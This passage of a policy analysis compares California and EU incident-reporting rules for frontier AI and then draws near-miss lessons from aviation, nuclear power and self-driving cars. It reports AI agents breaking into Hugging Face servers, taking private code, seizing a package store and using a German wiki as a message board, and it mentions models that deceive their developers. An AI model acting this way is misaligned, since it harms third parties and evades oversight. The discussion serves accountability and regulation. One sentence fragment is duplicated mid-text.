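The choice of reportable events matters more than the deadline, and the state has not settled it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the recommendations, calls for expanded incident reporting, but its summary does not list the events to be added. The act's annual review will not settle the question either, because it requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident".

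The attorney general's lawsuit, filed two days before the recommendations, relies on other parts of the law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community that a court can order a company to end. He wants OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If so, officials have had trouble getting records even after a public attack and a subpoena, and a four-item incident form would not have given them much more.

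The next changes will probably fall to a new governor. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom announced plans for an executive order that would let state agencies start preparing for new AI laws before the Legislature passes them. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. A special session would allow the bills to take effect immediately, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law but has not yet defined an incident.

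## The EU AI Act: serious incidents and the question of unreleased models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU rules cover some events that California's leave out, such as the theft of a model's weights. They also set shorter deadlines for some events and much larger fines. But the Act mainly regulates products on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that a developer only tests or uses internally.

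### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) says the duty covers any frontier developer that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

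Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

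This is broader than California's definition in most respects. It doesn't require a loss of control, for example, so if the duty had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to report serious harm that the flattering version of GPT-4o caused to a user. Property damage also doesn't have to exceed $1 billion.

The Act gives no figure for property damage, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be to count as serious. A developer must therefore judge this itself, as it does in California.

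The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the Act among the laws and policies that define incidents by harm that has already happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights, but no equivalent to California's clause on models that deceive their developers.

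That paper also identifies a practical problem with waiting for harm before requiring a report. A developer may see its model help someone with a chemical weapon, or discover that someone has copied its weights, but be unable to see what that person does next. If harm follows months later in another country, the developer may never learn that it had something to report.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

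The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report on a serious incident. Kodama and Chen summarise these deadlines.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of a model's weights | 5 days |
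| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days |

It makes sense that a death has a longer reporting deadline than a security breach. An intruder or a runaway agent may still be active when the company discovers a breach, so an early warning can limit the damage, whereas it may take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

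Under the five-day category, signatories must report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, which California's law does not require.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and some other companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined. It still has the duty in Article 55 but must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. When one of Meta's models hacked another organisation during a test, the company was therefore not bound by the Code's five-day deadline. Only the Act's vaguer wording could apply, and only if the Act covered the test.

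After the first report, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, the corrective measures and a root-cause analysis. The Future of Life Institute adds to this list the timeline, the harm, the people affected and the model's part in the incident. California requires only a short statement and no follow-up.

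The updates could be especially useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's first account misidentified the agents' main motive. Under the Code, a developer that had sent such an account to the AI Office would later have to explain the causes in full. If the incident ended on 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all use of its research prototype, the final report would have been due by 23 September. OpenAI had published its technical report four weeks before that date, so it could have included all its findings.

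Signatories must also look for incidents they haven't noticed themselves. They have to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies that build on their models how to report a problem. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may slightly reassure a company's lawyers, but it is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission could still open an investigation based on the facts in a report.

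### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The Act also uses the term "serious incident" in Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. This category is defined by what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. Companies report these incidents to national authorities instead of the AI Office (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

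The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review, but it did not postpone Article 55.

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only Article 73, which makes the two duties easy to confuse. A frontier developer can use it to see how the Commission interprets "serious harm" for a hiring tool, but the guidance expressly excludes general-purpose models.

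### Models that never leave the company

Companies use their best models internally before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to METR's Frontier Risk Report, companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. Companies never release some models, such as OpenAI's research prototype.

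Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments for and against reading the Act to cover it. Much depends on the Act's distinction between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software that makes it usable. The Act covers a system once a company places it on the EU market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

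Read literally, the Act does not cover a model that its developer keeps to itself. Article 3(63) supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights.

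The best argument that the Act does cover unreleased models comes from the same recital. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Suppose a company gives engineers in Dublin a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model. The agent is a system and the engineers use it in the EU, so on this reading the Act covers the model.

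Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the broader argument that any use of a model in the developer's own business places it on the market. The Commission's guidelines give the broader argument some support, since they list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of market placement. But that argument would leave very little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and legislators presumably meant the two terms to differ.

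A total exclusion would also mean, oddly, that the Act would cover a company's internal use of a narrow system, such as one that sorts job applications, but not its use of a far more powerful general-purpose model to develop other AI. Pistillo acknowledges the possible reply that the Act generally places lighter duties on models than on systems.

EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let a recital override them. A developer could therefore argue that Recital 97 cannot extend the Act to a model that Article 2 leaves out. The Commission could reply that the recital merely explains what "placing on the market" means. The Commission's reading is the more natural one, but the question remains open.

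t is the more natural reading, but the question remains open.

### The exemptions for research and testing

Even if the Act does cover internal models, it has two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and compares it with EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps engineers build the next product. The comparison has limits, since scientific research can also be very large in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider.

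Article 2(8), which matters more for incident reporting, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption for a model intended for internal use ends when staff start using it. Many training accidents and evaluation surprises happen before then. For instance, the exemption would probably cover an unreleased model that leaves notes for other agents during training.

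The line between testing and use can be unclear. Anthropic let its staff provisionally use several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the model was in late-stage training. If an accident happened in training during those weeks, Anthropic could argue that the model was still in pre-release development, and the AI Office could reply that it was already in service.

The Code contains some support for a wider view. Delaney and colleagues point out that it defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and requires signatories to protect against models that sabotage the company or copy their own weights out of it. They still describe the EU rules on internal use as less clear than California's.

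The most convincing reading is that the reporting duty applies to an unreleased model once staff in the EU use it for their work, but not while the company is only training or testing it. A developer might try to avoid the duty by keeping the model away from its European offices, but this might not work because the Act also applies to systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU.

### The Hugging Face attack under EU law

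Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the attack had to be reported. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and he reads Article 55's reporting duty as applying only to models on the market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

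Küsters's argument is strong for the research prototype, which ran about 95% of the agents, but much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that ran the rest. Article 2(8) exempts tests before a model reaches the market, but not every test a company runs on it afterwards. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, and that model's agents contributed to the attack, OpenAI probably had to report it.

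If OpenAI had run the evaluation with only the prototype, the duty to report would probably not have applied, unless staff in the EU were also using the prototype for their work. The agents could still have taken the same code and data from Hugging Face. It is hard to see why a regulator's right to hear about an attack should depend on which model powered one agent in twenty.

OpenAI could also have argued that the harm was not serious enough, since nobody died and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. But the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and took private code, which fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI might reply that Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, but that would be an awkward argument for a company that has signed the Code.

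OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline starting then would have ended on 25 July. But if OpenAI had treated the earlier takeover of its package store, found on 5 July, as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even then, the duty would have applied only if a model covered by the Act had taken part in the takeover.

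### Which reports are publicly known

On 7 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki that the company's agents used as a message board, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that he would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The agents had begun posting in May, and the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before researchers made it public.

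It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki event because it thought the event met the definition of a serious incident, or reported it voluntarily. The agents left about 18,000 posts on the wiki, but they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the models involved were on the market.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about another case, a security incident called "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report from the company.

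OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Herbosch and Bastians, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether this was a formal serious-incident report. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the attack and Anthropic's three break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

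Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These subjects go well beyond incident reporting, so the requests don't show that the Commission believes either company broke its duty to report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still included the questioning of both companies among the main developments on 24 November.

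### What the AI Office can do with a report

Reports to the AI Office are not public. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Article 55 allows for reports to national authorities where appropriate, and in the wiki case these could have included a German authority. The article does not require anyone to publish the reports, pass their lessons to other developers or notify the victim.

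The AI Office has stronger powers to obtain information than Cal OES. Until 2 August 2026 it could engage with developers only informally, but it can now demand technical documents and other information under Article 91. Companies that fail to respond or give misleading answers can be fined. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the first of three escalating powers. The office can also evaluate models. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

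The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Recalls would do little about a research prototype, though, because nobody outside the company has it.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development. The EU rules therefore give officials some access to a model before it reaches the market, even if an accident in testing is not reportable. Officials are least likely to learn about a model that the developer never plans to sell.

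Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can do. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with these powers had 36 people. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research needed an AI model's help to read about 1,300 transcripts from a single attack. The office would have to do similar work for every serious incident it wanted to check, alongside its other duties.

### What outsiders can see in Europe and California

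Neither law requires officials to publish a developer's report. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found no mechanism in either law for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, so both laws miss small events that matter only in combination. The message board, the port sweep and the takeover of the package store would have been a good test of such a mechanism.

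| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer has reported a particular event | The Commission has confirmed one report and said it had not received another | Not publicly known for any event |
| The cause of an incident | Code signatories must send the AI Office a root-cause analysis, but nobody has to publish it | Cal OES does not have to ask for one |
| The number of reports | Article 55 requires no public total | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 |
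| Risks from internal use | Code signatories describe their own use of a model in a report to the AI Office | Large developers publish a framework and send Cal OES confidential summaries |

So far, the EU has told outsiders more about individual cases. Commission spokespeople told journalists that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but had not formally reported the RubyGems incident. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company reports with what it discloses publicly. But the Commission chose to answer, and journalists could ask only because they had already heard about the incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) could still write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

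Employees can also report to the AI Office through its online whistleblower tool, and since August 2026 EU law has protected them from retaliation if it governs their employment contracts. Most people at developers based in California are not covered and have to rely on that state's protections. Signatories of the Code have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, but that promise is harder for an employee to enforce than a statutory right.

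California's law clearly covers internal use, which is its main advantage over the EU AI Act. Large developers have to publish how they manage the risk from models that only their own staff use, so outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rules, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. Code signatories describe their internal use to the AI Office, but outsiders can't see those descriptions. From 2027 Californians should also learn each year how many critical safety incidents developers reported, including any that journalists hadn't heard of, while Article 55 doesn't guarantee Europeans such a figure.

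## What near-miss reports have taught in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars

The Californian and European laws leave out most near misses. The US aviation and nuclear power industries have studied near misses for nearly half a century, and since the mid-2010s California has collected a rough equivalent from companies testing self-driving cars. Pilots voluntarily report their own mistakes, nuclear plants must report certain failures, and self-driving car companies report crashes and times when a driver took over from the software.

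### Aviation: confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

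The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to create a near-miss reporting scheme. But pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting it. The FAA funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

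Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender for details. The analysts are not allowed to also work for the FAA or an airline. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the sender's name and destroys the original report, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. An older FAA circular says the system had run for more than 34 years without a breach of confidentiality.

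People who send reports also get limited immunity. If a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA cannot use the report as evidence. The FAA may still find out in some other way and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that show the pilot is unqualified, and it is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the sender's name attached. The immunity therefore applies mainly to honest mistakes that did no serious harm, and investigators can still deal with the rest.

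The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million, and NASA had used them to issue over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so most of the work is reading reports that lead to neither a database entry nor an alert.

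One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. Pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the loop, so a pilot who followed the chart correctly could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. After NASA passed this on, an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because it has no authority over anyone in aviation.

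This is good evidence that a report removed a hazard, though nobody can tell whether it prevented a collision. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activity during critical parts of a flight. Many people worked on those changes, so the system's share is hard to judge. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

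### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

The FAA advises against using reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to measure trends. NASA does not investigate the reports except where it issues an alert, and people misjudge what they experience. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Some people have never heard of the system, and others may report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule.

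The totals would be a misleading measure of danger even if every report were accurate. Monthly reports rose about 22-fold between the scheme's early days and 2023, but over that period filing a report became easier, more people knew about the scheme, and there were more flights.

### The warnings over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration had failed to act on data showing repeated close encounters there (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

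Homendy (2026), the Board's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 in just one reporting programme. Other reports went to ASRS. Controllers at the airport had identified a hotspot where the two aircraft later collided. After a near-collision in that area in 2013, some of them proposed moving or closing the nearby stretch of helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. It also refused to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

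The FAA had measurements as well as written reports. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. FlightGlobal reported a total of 15,214 such events and quoted Homendy as saying the FAA could have used the data at any time. FAA software flagged 874 events around the airport for review over three years, but the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and had no standard measure of when two aircraft were "too close".

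Some of the people who could have reduced the danger did not know about it. When a helicopter triggers a collision warning in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its helicopters had caused such warnings. The Board has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved while the data are still available, and to publish a database of close encounters that uses an objective definition.

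Too many warnings had also made serious ones harder to recognise. Research cited by the Board estimates that 81–87% of controllers' conflict alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions.

Before this accident, pilots and controllers had used the reporting systems to identify the hazard and in some cases suggest the remedy, but the FAA did not act. A near-miss scheme for AI could fail in the same way if the agency receiving the reports has no duty to respond to them.

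### Nuclear power: how close did it come?

Nuclear regulators have a better method for deciding which reports matter. In 1978 a committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse potential precursors to accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, an inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme set up in response, which remains independent of the NRC's licensing staff.

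Nuclear plants have to report certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of a safety system. A national laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, NRC analysts use a computer model of each plant to estimate the probability of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel).

If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, analysts estimate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. If something did disrupt the plant, such as a power cut, they estimate the probability of core damage given that disruption. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand.

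A hypothetical nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators, and one is broken for 90 days before anyone notices. The plant needs the generators only if the electricity grid fails, and it has one last cooling system if neither starts. The probabilities below are invented and assume that the failures are independent.

| What would have to go wrong | Both generators in order | One generator broken |
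|---|---|---|
| The grid fails during the 90 days | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The first generator fails to start | 0.05 | 1 |
| The second generator fails to start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The last cooling system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All four, leading to core damage | 0.00000025 | 0.000005 |

Multiplying down each column gives the bottom row. The fault raised the probability of core damage by

0.000005 − 0.00000025 = 0.00000475

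or about one in 210,000. That is above one in a million, so the broken generator is a precursor, even though the grid never failed and the plant never needed it.

Suppose that both generators are in working order but the grid fails. The first probability becomes 1, because that step has already happened, and the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 40,000. The calculation shows how much protection remained, even if the plant was undamaged.

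Real models contain many more sequences and have to allow for failures with a common cause. If a flood could disable both generators at once, for example, multiplying their separate failure rates would make the plant look much safer than it is.

### What the precursor programme found

According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants issued 165 reports in 2024, and 24 of them went to analysts. The NRC identified 10 accident precursors that year. One was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July. The reactor shut down automatically and its emergency generators started. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 4 in a million.

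Mandatory reports alone were not enough. Eight of the 10 precursors came through inspectors' findings, and one of them, a generator that failed during a test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, had no event report.

The number of precursors also depends on the threshold used. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a calculated probability of 6 in a million, higher than that of the South Texas event, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor. For events that shut down a reactor, the threshold can be higher than one in a million so that analysts don't spend time on routine shutdowns. It varies between plants, and at Waterford it was 18 in a million. Anyone comparing plants therefore needs the probabilities as well as the number of precursors.

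The programme can find patterns that no single plant would notice. Sixteen precursors from 2022 to 2024 involved failed emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. Each plant might have treated its own failure as bad luck. Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade, but a regulator would have good reason to look at generators across the industry.

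It is harder to show that the programme has made reactors safer. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any decade since the programme began. The NRC interprets the absence of rising trends as a sign that plants manage risk well and that its own oversight works. That is plausible, but the figures don't separate the effect of studying precursors from the effects of inspections, better equipment or the closure of old reactors. The programme has most clearly improved the NRC's own knowledge, because analysts use real events to correct their models of each plant.

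The NRC released its 2025 report in June 2026. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", the category of event that the NRC must report to Congress. Significant precursors belong to that category, so there were apparently none that year.

### Self-driving cars: figures that could not be compared

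Regulators of self-driving cars had no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, so they asked companies for simpler figures. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the annual totals and the miles driven.

The definition covers cases where the technology fails and cases where the safe operation of the car requires the driver to take over immediately. Companies have to judge whether the second applies. If a driver takes over because a cyclist looks unsteady, one company may report it for safety reasons, while another may run a simulation, conclude that the software would have avoided the cyclist, and leave it out.

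In the reports for 2018, Apple had roughly one disengagement per mile and Waymo, Google's sister company, had one per 11,000 miles. Waymo's technology was far more advanced, but Apple had told its drivers to take over early and had counted takeovers generously. The companies also chose where to test, and a mile on an empty suburban road is much easier than a mile in central San Francisco. Nobody could tell from the totals how much of the gap came from the cars.

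The figures also gave companies an incentive to test less safely. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, so a company could improve its position by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

In June 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a person's constant attention. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must report even if the software handed over control a second before impact.

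The definition is clear, but companies differed in which crashes they could detect. In NHTSA's first set of data, covering about 10 months to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla also had a very large number of cars with driver assistance on the road. NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies, partly because it lacked the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates.

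The order has still helped NHTSA find particular problems. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reported crashes in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was on and sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few for a good estimate of how often the software fails, but they were enough to suggest a shared cause.

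NHTSA relaxed parts of the order in 2025. Since June of that year, companies have had five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates. For self-driving cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies report less serious crashes once a month if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order still does not cover near misses.

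In California, companies testing self-driving cars must also report collisions to the DMV within 10 days. In 2025, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific reports on events such as failures of the driving system and cars that become stuck, but the disengagement reports due at the start of 2026 still used the old definition. Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so the DMV no longer depends only on the company's account.

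### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit her first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

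More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. In its first report to NHTSA, filed that day, the company said that the taxi had braked and hit the pedestrian but left out the dragging. It left out the dragging again in its follow-up report 10 days after the crash. The video Cruise showed to journalists ended before the dragging.

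Cruise also met the DMV on 3 October. Cruise said it had played the full video, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The law firm found that Cruise had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had disrupted some of its meetings with officials, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

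| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of its permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine, with an admission that it had filed a false report |

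The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company that had cost General Motors billions. The permit suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The regulator that controlled permits had much more influence than any that could only impose a fine.

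Cruise's first report was accurate but incomplete, and NHTSA could not have discovered the omission from the report alone. The DMV needed the video, and it knew to ask for it because another agency had heard a fuller account. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the video is the transcript, which California's incident form does not require.

### Do small events predict disasters?

Part of the case for collecting near misses depends on an old idea about accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury in a workplace there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. His followers drew these as a pyramid and argued that reducing the accidents at the bottom would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

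More recent figures confirm that harmless events are much more common than harmful ones. In their 2025 study of reporting in nine industries, Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite research suggesting that fewer near misses can mean fewer harmful events. If so, a company can learn from hundreds of harmless incidents instead of waiting for a disaster.

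Critics reply that events at the bottom of the pyramid often have different causes from those at the top. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The site's rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, had been improving. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken that improvement for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe.

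The nuclear data support the critics on one point. A regulator that judged plants by the number of precursors alone would concentrate on the wrong plants. Two of the decade's 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk that Hunter calculated. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Preventing half of the other 72 would have removed less than a fifth of the total risk.

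But those two events were also precursors, and the NRC could recognise their importance because it had a model of what might have happened next. Near Washington, the close calls involved the same kinds of aircraft, in the same airspace and with the same weak safeguard as the fatal collision, so they were a very good warning. It is useful to ask whether a minor event could have become a disaster if one or two other things had gone wrong. Counting events without asking this can do more harm than good if managers start to treat a low total as proof of safety.

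For AI, this means that a thousand complaints about wrong answers may be less useful for judging the risk of a serious break-in than one case of an agent that escapes its sandbox and finds nothing valuable outside it.

### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

ASRS worked because the people reporting trusted the organisation that received their reports. AI has no equivalent organisation. The AI Office receives reports and can also seek fines, while Cal OES may pass what it learns to California's attorney general. Wei and Heim found that few systems successfully combine learning from incidents with holding companies responsible, because the threat of punishment discourages candid reports. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

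Immunity in aviation also addressed pilots' fear of losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer, and the employer is more likely to fear a lawsuit, so a promise like the FAA's would do little for either. Protection from lawsuits can encourage reporting in other fields. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

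An independent host does not ensure that companies take part. NASA runs a similar scheme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more enthusiastic. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI workers have almost none.

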